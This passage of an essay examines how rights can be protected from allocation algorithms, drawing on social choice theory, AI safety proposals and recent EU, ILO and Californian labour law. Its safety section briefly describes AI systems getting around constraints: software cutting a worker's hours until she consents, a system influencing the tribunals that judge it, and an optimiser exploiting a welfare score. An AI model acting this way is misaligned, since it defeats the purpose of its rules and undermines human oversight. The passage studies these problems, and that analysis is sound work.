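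An allocator could apply Sen's idea by leaving meddlesome preferences out of its objective function, but it would have to decide which preferences are meddlesome. A colleague's spiteful preference for Ana to work nights is easy to exclude. Ben also wants her on nights, but his preference is harder to classify because he has to work the shift when she doesn't.

Rights can also conflict without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana and Ben may each choose the early or the late shift. Ana wants to work with Ben, who wants to avoid her. If they are on the same shift, the roster violates Ben's right, because he would rather switch. If they are on different shifts, it violates Ana's right, because she would rather join him. Each of the four possible rosters therefore violates someone's right. Gibbard's remedy was to protect a preference only if the person holds it whatever the other does. Neither Ana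 nor Ben has such a preference, so the software could override both.

It seems odd that two people should lose control of their own shifts because each cares where the other is. In 1992, Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik instead treated a right as a permitted move in a game. On this view, Ana has a right to pick a shift but not to get a particular combination of shifts. She and Ben each pick, and the result stands. One of them will be disappointed, but nobody has violated anyone's rights. In the book example, this approach still leads to b, even though both men would prefer another outcome.

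The game approach is the best of these accounts of rights for an allocation system. Software that correctly predicts that Ana dislikes night shifts and puts her on days satisfies Sen's formal condition, even if she has no way to refuse. The game approach requires the software to give her a move, such as a working refusal button, and to accept her choice even when it contradicts the prediction.

### Voting on a chatbot's values

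Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, asks whether people who disagree could train a model democratically. He uses two impossibility theorems, Sen's and an earlier one by Kenneth Arrow.

Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can always give a consistent ranking, respect unanimity and compare each pair of options without regard to the others, unless one person's preferences always prevail. An example from Mishra shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

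| Share of raters | 30% | 45% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| Second choice | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
| Third choice | Answer 3 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |

Answer 2 gets the most first-choice votes. But if the least popular answer drops out and its supporters switch to their second choice, Answer 1 wins by 55 to 45. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish the voting rules they use, which is sensible even if one rejects the rest of his argument.

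He also concludes from Sen's theorem that no model trained in this way can respect everyone's private preferences, so developers should align models with narrower groups. His illustration doesn't work. It uses three statements about a political party, which say that the party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The first rater has the right to decide between 3 and 1, and the second between 2 and 3, which puts 3 over 1 and 2 over 3. But they don't both prefer 1 to 2, so there is no cycle and statement 2 wins. To recreate Sen's case, the second rater would have to rank them 1, 2, 3, but that rater is supposed to deny that the party is fascist.

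A bad example doesn't invalidate the theorem, but the theorem proves less than Mishra claims. It shows that no rule works for every possible set of preferences. It doesn't show that a model will violate somebody's rights given the preferences people actually have, let alone that it will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A chatbot can also give different users different answers, which helps if each user cares only about her own. But Prude and Lewd cared about each other's reading, so separate chatbots would satisfy them only if developers ignored each one's preferences about the other's chatbot, which is Sen's own solution.

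Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit are more hopeful. Reddy reports in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that they suggest AI systems should follow the values on which society broadly agrees and fall back on fundamental rights where it doesn't. Applied mechanically to the book case, this proposal brings back the cycle, because Prude and Lewd agree on a over b and disagree about the other two pairs, which their rights then settle as before. The proposal needs a rule for whether agreement or rights take priority when they conflict.

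Later work makes more specific assumptions about preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies people whose preferences have a simple linear form and looks for ways to combine them that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows her preferences. This would remove Ana's incentive to exaggerate her dislike of nights, but it would not give her a protected sphere, because whoever won the draw would decide for everyone.

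### Negative rights as safety constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose building negative rights into AI systems. These rights forbid interference with a person, unlike positive rights, which entitle her to something, such as schooling. Each AI system would pursue its owner's goal within the limits set by negative rights. A plan would comply if a designated court or tribunal would judge that it did. The system would learn to predict such judgments from case law, statutes and human feedback. Before acting, it would drop any plan that looked too risky.

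They choose negative rights because countries with very different values already protect people against killing and torture. Their other early examples are security of the person and property. They don't include a right to refuse a job among these, though they refer readers to longer lists in human rights treaties. They also allow for new rights, such as a right not to be lied to by AI systems.

Their technical proposal uses both weights and constraints. The system blocks any plan whose risk of violating a right is above some threshold, and subtracts a penalty for smaller risks. Let $R_{\max}$ be the most the system can earn from its ordinary task. They set the penalty for a violation at $R_{\max}/p$, so a plan that has a chance $q$ of violating the right scores at most

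$$R_{\max} - q\,\frac{R_{\max}}{p} = R_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is greater than $p$, so the system would do better to do nothing, which scores 0. The formula makes sense only if $p$ is the largest chance of a violation that the designers will accept, though the article's wording could suggest that $p$ is the chance that the system respects the right.

In the enlarged warehouse, $R_{\max}$ is 240 pallets. If designers accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of violating a right, the penalty is 240,000 pallets, and no roster could make a certain violation worthwhile. But if output rose tenfold again and nobody updated the penalty, the system might accept a risk of up to 1 in 100. The penalty works like a side constraint only while the possible reward has a known ceiling.

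Some goals have no natural upper limit. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine a system that tries to give its owner as many happy descendants as possible. Designers could compress the score so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99, but this would change which gambles the system chooses. An owner might prefer a 25 per cent chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50 per cent chance of 100, because the expected numbers are 250 and 50. On the compressed scale, the first gamble is worth about 25 points and the second 45, so the system would choose the second.

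A system may also obey the letter of a constraint while defeating its purpose, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Mazor's Two-Kidney Tax gets around a ban on compulsory surgery in this way. If a programmer forbids the warehouse software to put Ana on nights without her consent, the software might cut her day hours until she consents. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope to reduce this danger by teaching the system the general values behind the rules and making them part of its goal, so that it has less incentive to get around them.

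Relying on a tribunal also gives a system an incentive to influence the judges, since doing so can help it meet its constraints. Under one proposal, the system predicts the consequences of each plan, and chance then determines whether the plan is carried out. If it is, the operators check the prediction. If not, a later tribunal, which the plan has not influenced, judges it from its description. Those who proposed this still regard the problem as unsolved.

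### Governing by a welfare score

Someone might hope to avoid all these constraints by writing a better objective function. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare score that governments could use to limit automation. It multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E.$$

$A$ is agency, which depends on working hours, employment and whether wages reach a living-wage floor. $W$ is well-being, which rises as people gain time for family and rest. $E$ is economic stability, which depends on income per head, inequality and employment. The score is the product of all three, so it falls to zero if any of them does, which should stop a government from sacrificing one entirely for the others.

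Kandasamy tested the score in simulated economies with three software agents, representing government, industry and the population. One set of agents followed a formula for the best level of automation, while the other learned by trial and error, with the score as their reward. In an economy modelled on the United States, the learning agents automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Well-being rose from 1 to between 2.0 and 2.4, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. The total score reached 1.4 to 1.7, higher than the formula-based agents achieved. But pay had fallen below the living-wage floor, so people had too little money to enjoy their ample free time.

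The simulation shows how an optimiser can exploit a score that looks balanced, though it is not evidence about what would happen in a real economy. Multiplying the components kept agency from falling to zero but still let it fall by a quarter. Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score, so this proposal to govern by a single number also needs a side constraint.

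That constraint still wouldn't protect anyone's right to refuse work. At the parameter values Kandasamy lists, the employment rate enters the formula twice. If a government raised employment from 90 to 100 per cent by conscripting everyone without a job, and nothing else changed, the score would rise by about 23 per cent. The "agency" component would also rise, because it measures whether people have work and adequate pay but not whether they chose the job.

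### Omissions, small risks and clashing rights

A system that does nothing violates no negative rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive duties because they think these fall naturally on states and that it would be strange to require every AI system to provide health care or pensions. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot but much less so for software that assigns all of a region's nurses, since the roster it chooses could leave a village without care.

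They note that even a right to health care has a negative side, because nobody may interfere with a person's access to it. But what counts as interference can be unclear. If the village had a nurse yesterday, software that moves her to the city seems to take away the villagers' care. If the software instead starts each week from a blank roster, it merely fails to send her, though the villagers end up in the same position.

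Designers could try to cover omissions by telling the system to minimise rights violations by anyone. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because such a system would violate one person's rights if that prevented two similar violations elsewhere. It would force Ana to work nights if that stopped two other depots from forcing their workers to do the same. A side constraint instead limits what the system itself may do, so the system would allow some harms it could have prevented.

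Small risks pose a problem for safety constraints, as smoke did for self-ownership. Designers have to accept some chance of a violation, but limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a system takes 10,000 independent actions a day, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of violating a right, the chance of at least one violation that day is about 63 per cent. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that Americans tolerate about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles. At that rate, a million robots would cause about 130 deaths a year.

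A yearly limit on total risk would prevent this build-up, but it would make one person's protection depend on what the system had already done to others. A worker might be safe from a dangerous assignment in December only because the software had reached the limit by November. Limiting each person's risk seems fairer, though the total would still grow with the number of people the system manages.

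Whether rights conflict depends partly on which kinds of rights the system is built to protect. If every right is negative and the system can safely do nothing, it can always avoid violating any of them. For instance, if Ana, Ben and Chloe all refuse nights, the software can leave the night shift empty. But if patients have a claim to the insulin that the night shift provides, their claim conflicts with the workers' right to refuse.

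Courts settle many such conflicts by weighing one right against another. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that most human rights are "qualified", so a court may limit free speech to protect privacy in one case and do the opposite in another. Freedom from torture is a rare absolute right, which courts don't weigh against anything. Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI system could learn to imitate this weighing. A protected sphere built this way would still contain weights, but these would mainly compare rights with other rights. The patients' need for insulin could then count against Ana's veto, but 50 more pallets of ordinary freight could not.

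## What does the law already keep out of an algorithm's reach?

A company that builds a protected sphere into its software can remove it at any time unless a law prevents it. Lawmakers in Europe and California have recently passed several laws that limit how software directs people at work, using four kinds of rules. Some rules ban a use of software outright. Others allow it but require a person to make or check the decision, require an explanation, or require the company to consult workers before changing the system. Only the bans work like Ana's veto, which kept her off nights no matter how much output rose.

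The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, covers similar companies worldwide in its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* summarises several laws for ordinary employers that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026.

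| | European Union directive | ILO convention | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | People who work through platforms | People who work through platforms | Employees |
| Reading workers' emotions | Banned | No specific rule | Banned, with an exception for safety |
| Dismissing someone or closing an account | A person must decide | Review "as appropriate" | Software alone may not decide a dismissal |
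| Assigning work and setting pay | Company must explain on request | Company must explain significant decisions that harm the worker | No general rule |

Ana's warehouse employs her directly rather than through an app, so the directive would probably not protect her. About a quarter of EU workers have their hours set by software, and most are in her position. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises the same problem for the convention, since ordinary employers use many of the same tools as platforms.

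### Data that platforms may not use

Suppose Ana leaves the warehouse and joins an app that sends temporary staff to any warehouse that asks for them. Article 7 of the European Union directive now forbids the app's automated systems to do any of the following:

- process data on her emotional or psychological state
- process data from her private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
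- collect data about her while she is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether she will join a union, bargain collectively or use another fundamental right
- infer such things as her ethnic origin, migration status, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation
- identify her by comparing her face or other biometric data with a database of other people.

The company may still check a worker's face against her own stored photograph where other laws allow it. The bans apply from the start of recruitment and protect her even if she is self-employed.

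Ana can't sign these protections away, whereas Nozick's Ana could delete the hard constraint on her nights for money. According to a recital (an introductory passage that explains a law's reasons), platform workers often have no "genuine free choice" about their data because they could lose work by refusing, so platforms should not rely on their consent. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but Article 7 contains no exception for consent.

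The bans restrict kinds of data, so the app can still reach the same result with data they do not cover. It is not allowed to record that Ana is worn down, but it can record that she has just finished a double shift and that people who have done so accept 90 per cent of offers. It can also use her past refusals to estimate what she would accept for a night's work, and nothing in Article 7 specifically forbids using that estimate to set her pay. The article therefore protects some of what Cohen called the "inner economy", but not this estimate, which would be worth most to an employer.

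Bans can also block help that workers would welcome, such as a camera that could save a driver's life by detecting that he is nodding off. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions. It makes an exception for safety, though National Law Review notes that employers still have to work out how far the exception extends. Article 7 has no such exception, so whether a platform can use the camera may depend on whether drowsiness counts as a state of health.

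### Manipulation and brain data

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

True stories about friendly night crews would probably pass this test, since they deceive nobody and a change of shift may not count as significant harm. The Act also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Tiredness isn't on that list, so an app that waited for Ana to finish a double shift probably wouldn't break the rule if it exploited only her fatigue, though it might if it exploited her debts. Much of the preference shaping that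 troubles philosophers is therefore legal in Europe as long as nobody is seriously harmed.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, so it doesn't cover software that judges a nurse's mood from the wording of her emails. The platform directive covers any personal data about emotional state, so a courier has more specific protection here than a hospital nurse.

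Chile has gone furthest in protecting information from the brain itself, amending its constitution in 2021 to cover both brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, then bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv and objected that the company was keeping his data. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data. California's AB 1883 stops employers from using AI surveillance to collect "neural data", meaning data from measuring activity in an employee's nervous system. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

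These rules follow the narrow view of mental integrity, according to which the main danger is a device that reads or alters the brain. But an employer can learn Ana's weak moments from her phone, without any such device.

### Compulsory work and its exceptions

The main international ban on compulsory work is the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930. It defines forced labour as work that is exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. A second convention, from 1957, specifically bans using forced labour to mobilise workers for economic development. A country that had ratified both could not legally let Quantity Max force people to work in coal mines because the economy needed coal.

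The 1930 convention leaves five things outside its definition:

- compulsory military service, for purely military work
- normal civic obligations
- work required of convicted prisoners, under public supervision and not for private companies
- work in emergencies such as wars, floods and epidemics that endanger the population
- minor communal services, if the community has had a say in whether they are needed.

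The fourth exception resembles a threshold that limits which gains count. A government might lawfully order Ana to work the night shift if patients were about to die for lack of insulin during an epidemic, but not to deliver a million parcels an hour sooner. A shortage of rural doctors fits the exception badly because it may last for decades, so Stanczyk's compulsory service would have to rely on students having agreed to it in advance.

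The definition protects a courier who works because his rent is due less well, since he signed up himself and nobody threatened to punish him if he didn't. The law here is closer to Nozick's view than to Cohen's, because poverty alone does not normally make a job forced labour.

ILO Convention No. 193 gives platform workers a limited right to refuse work. Article 5 requires governments to take measures to let them leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health, "without suffering undue consequences". A courier could stop riding on an icy evening, provided he told the platform without delay. The platform could not properly close his account, but he might still lose the delivery fee. Article 5 would give him no right to refuse a route simply because he disliked it.

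### Consent to treatment and donation

The law on people's bodies usually starts from consent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent in medicine and forbids making the human body or its parts a source of financial gain. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which not every European country has joined, lets patients withdraw their consent at any time. It allows surgeons to remove an organ from a living donor only to treat someone else, and only when there is no suitable organ from a dead donor and no comparably effective treatment.

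This arrangement fits Radin's test and is nearly the opposite of what Fabre proposes. An allocation system under these rules can rank patients for a donated kidney, as the British scheme does for livers, but it can't treat healthy people as a supply of organs.

Courts have been more willing to accept pressure that stops short of forcing a procedure on someone. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech rules on childhood vaccination. The authorities could fine parents who refused and keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but could not vaccinate a child by force. The ruling rested on protecting public health, so it offers little support for Mazor's Two-Kidney Tax, but it does treat penalising a refusal very differently from overriding it.

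### Decisions a person has to make

Many of the new rules let software advise but reserve some decisions for people. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a Californian law, AB 1979, that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Article 10 of the European Union's platform work directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end the contract, or do something equally damaging.

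The rule lets software handle ordinary dispatch, but it can be hard to say where dispatch ends. If the app blocks Ana from every shift for a week, it has restricted her account, because under a recital, limits on access to assignments count as restrictions. If it instead lets her see every shift but offers each one to 20 other people first, she may get just as little work, yet the company could call this normal ranking. A court would have to decide whether the damage was equivalent to that of a restriction, and Ana could complain only if she knew about the ranking.

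From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, someone must corroborate the output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. According to National Law Review, the employer can't use an output that fails this check. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.

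An employer could try to avoid the check by calling the software's score one factor among several. A manager who fires the ten lowest-scoring workers each month after a glance at their files would struggle to defend that description, but the worker may have to prove it false. The law is also much narrower than a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill covered independent contractors and decisions on hiring, promotion and job assignments.

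The ILO convention requires less. Article 15 gives platform workers access to a review of decisions to withhold their pay or close their accounts, but only "as appropriate". It also requires "appropriate human involvement" without defining it. A government could comply by requiring a person to decide every case, or perhaps to answer complaints afterwards.

### Does a human reviewer change the result?

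Human review adds little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends. Courts can examine whether the review was meaningful, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on European data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

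The evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes is mixed. The Swiss officers who placed refugees followed even random recommendations nearly every time. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the job such policies give them, and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable.

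A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova gives some reason to hope that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. The researchers examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, although they did not know about the fault. Information about each call that the score did not fully capture gave them a reason to disagree with it.

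None of this evidence measures whether review prevents unfair dismissals, but it suggests that reviewers need information besides the score and enough time to examine it. If a platform's software flags 2,000 accounts a week and five reviewers work 40 hours each, they have six minutes per account. That might be long enough to spot a duplicate record, but not to find out why a driver's ratings fell sharply after an argument with one group of passengers.

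The new laws try to address part of this problem. Under the European Union directive, platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not punish them for doing so. California's corroboration requirement makes the reviewer look at more than the system's output. Both approaches seem better than just requiring a "human in the loop", but it is too early to know how employers will apply them. A fairly simple test of a reviewer would be to add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects, with someone ready to stop the rest before they take effect.

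### What companies have to explain

For most other decisions, the law requires disclosure. Under Article 9 of the European Union directive, a platform must tell workers which decisions its software makes or supports, the main factors it uses, how much each counts, and how their own behaviour affects the results. It must also disclose the grounds for closing accounts. Workers must receive this information by their first day of work and before any change that affects their working conditions.

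This would help Cameron's drivers, who knew that a low rating could end their work but not how low it had to be. It wouldn't lower the minimum, though. A platform could announce that it closes accounts below a 90 per cent acceptance rate, explain this in plain language and have a person confirm each closure. If the rate itself broke no other rule, drivers would know the limit but could still decline no more than one ride in ten without risking their accounts.

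Article 11 also requires platforms to explain individual decisions. Ana could ask why the app had offered her a low fee and discuss the answer with a named contact. If the platform suspended her, it would have to give her written reasons by the day the suspension took effect. She could demand a review, and the platform would then have two weeks to reply.

The deadline for correcting a wrongful decision is oddly worded. Suppose the app suspends Ana on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The company has until 24 March to answer her. But if the suspension violated her rights, Article 11 requires correction within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which on a literal reading means by 15 March. National lawmakers will need to say which date counts.

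Disclosure is most useful when people can act on what they learn. The directive lets workers take their ratings and other work data to a competing platform free of charge, which could make it easier for a driver with years of good reviews to leave. It also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, and forbids platforms to monitor it. A driver who suspects that her pay rule is unfair could compare her pay with that of hundreds of others, which is often the only way to detect a pattern.

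The ILO convention requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, that automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how much this will affect their working conditions. Platforms do not have to disclose how much weight the systems give each factor. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which gives companies an argument for keeping pay formulas secret.

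California's SB 951 also requires disclosure when automation wholly or substantially causes mass layoffs, relocations or closures, though the layoffs can still go ahead. According to National Law Review, employers must name the job functions they are automating and the type of technology, and put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice.

### Consultation without a veto

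Article 13 of the European Union directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert, which matters because a shop steward is unlikely to be able to judge a dispatch model alone. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

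The platform must consult the workers' representatives, but it can go ahead over their objections. German law is stronger. It gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer that can't reach agreement with its council has to go to a conciliation board. That is a large difference for somebody worried about domination, because a company that only has to consult keeps the final say over the rules it imposes.

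The directive's consultation rules protect only people who have an employment relationship, as does its ban on using software to put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. A genuinely self-employed courier is covered by neither, but is covered by the data bans and the rule that a human must decide on account closures.

For this reason, much depends on who counts as an employee. The directive presumes employment where the facts indicate direction and control, and the platform must prove otherwise. Using automated systems to organise the work is part of the evidence, whatever the contract calls the worker. A company that wants to keep its couriers self-employed therefore has a reason to direct them less, and also to replace assignments with recommendations and bonuses that have the same effect. Courts will have to look at what happens to couriers who ignore these recommendations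 and bonuses.

### Objections from employers and unions

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. These costs depend on how thoroughly an employer does the check. If the five reviewers each cost €25 an hour, spending six minutes on each account costs €2.50, or €5,000 a week for 2,000 accounts. Spending two hours on each would cost €100,000 a week. An employer could reduce that cost by flagging fewer people, which is part of what the law's supporters want. But a small firm is less able to spread the cost of training and record-keeping.

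Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, based on the views of lawyers at Littler, a firm that represents employers, warns of legal uncertainty and a wave of claims from people who say they are really employees. This is a reasonable complaint about the directive's design, since the same app could face different employment tests in Lisbon and Warsaw. But governments could not agree on common European criteria, so they left the details to each country.

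Much of the employers' group and some governments also tried to block the convention until the end, according to Luján de Frías (2026) in *De España a Ginebra*, an opinion piece that celebrates the treaty as a victory for unions. Privacy International, by contrast, objected in *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* that a draft did not deal adequately with automated systems. The vague wording of Article 15 suggests that the final text only partly met this concern.

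European unions mainly object to delay. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told reporters that failing to implement the directive denies millions of workers basic rights, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, thought the delays were not very surprising. She was more worried that the Czech Republic might use the directive as a pretext to weaken labour law in other sectors. The directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering platform workers' general protection, but that clause does not mention employees in other sectors.

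### Which rules are in force?

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, when eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had also done so by the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met some of the directive's requirements.

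Some countries have older laws that already do part of what the directive requires. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023. Poland published a draft in August 2026 that goes beyond the directive's minimum. It would let the labour inspectorate start proceedings to reclassify workers without waiting for a worker to complain, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

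The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it. France's labour minister has admitted that France will be late, so a rider in Paris who loses his account must rely on existing French law and general data protection rules. The European Commission can send a late government a formal warning and eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for delaying a directive on whistle-blowers, and Human Rights Watch cites that case as a warning. Once national rules apply, platforms that break the data and oversight provisions can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

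The convention is further from taking effect. Delegates adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) notes that it binds only countries that ratify it. It enters into force a year after the second ratification, and news reports up to early December 2026 mention no ratifications. Mauritius has said it favours ratifying, and allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* reports that the country's labour ministry is first checking the text against national law. Even if two countries ratified by the end of December 2026, the convention would not bind them until the end of 2027.
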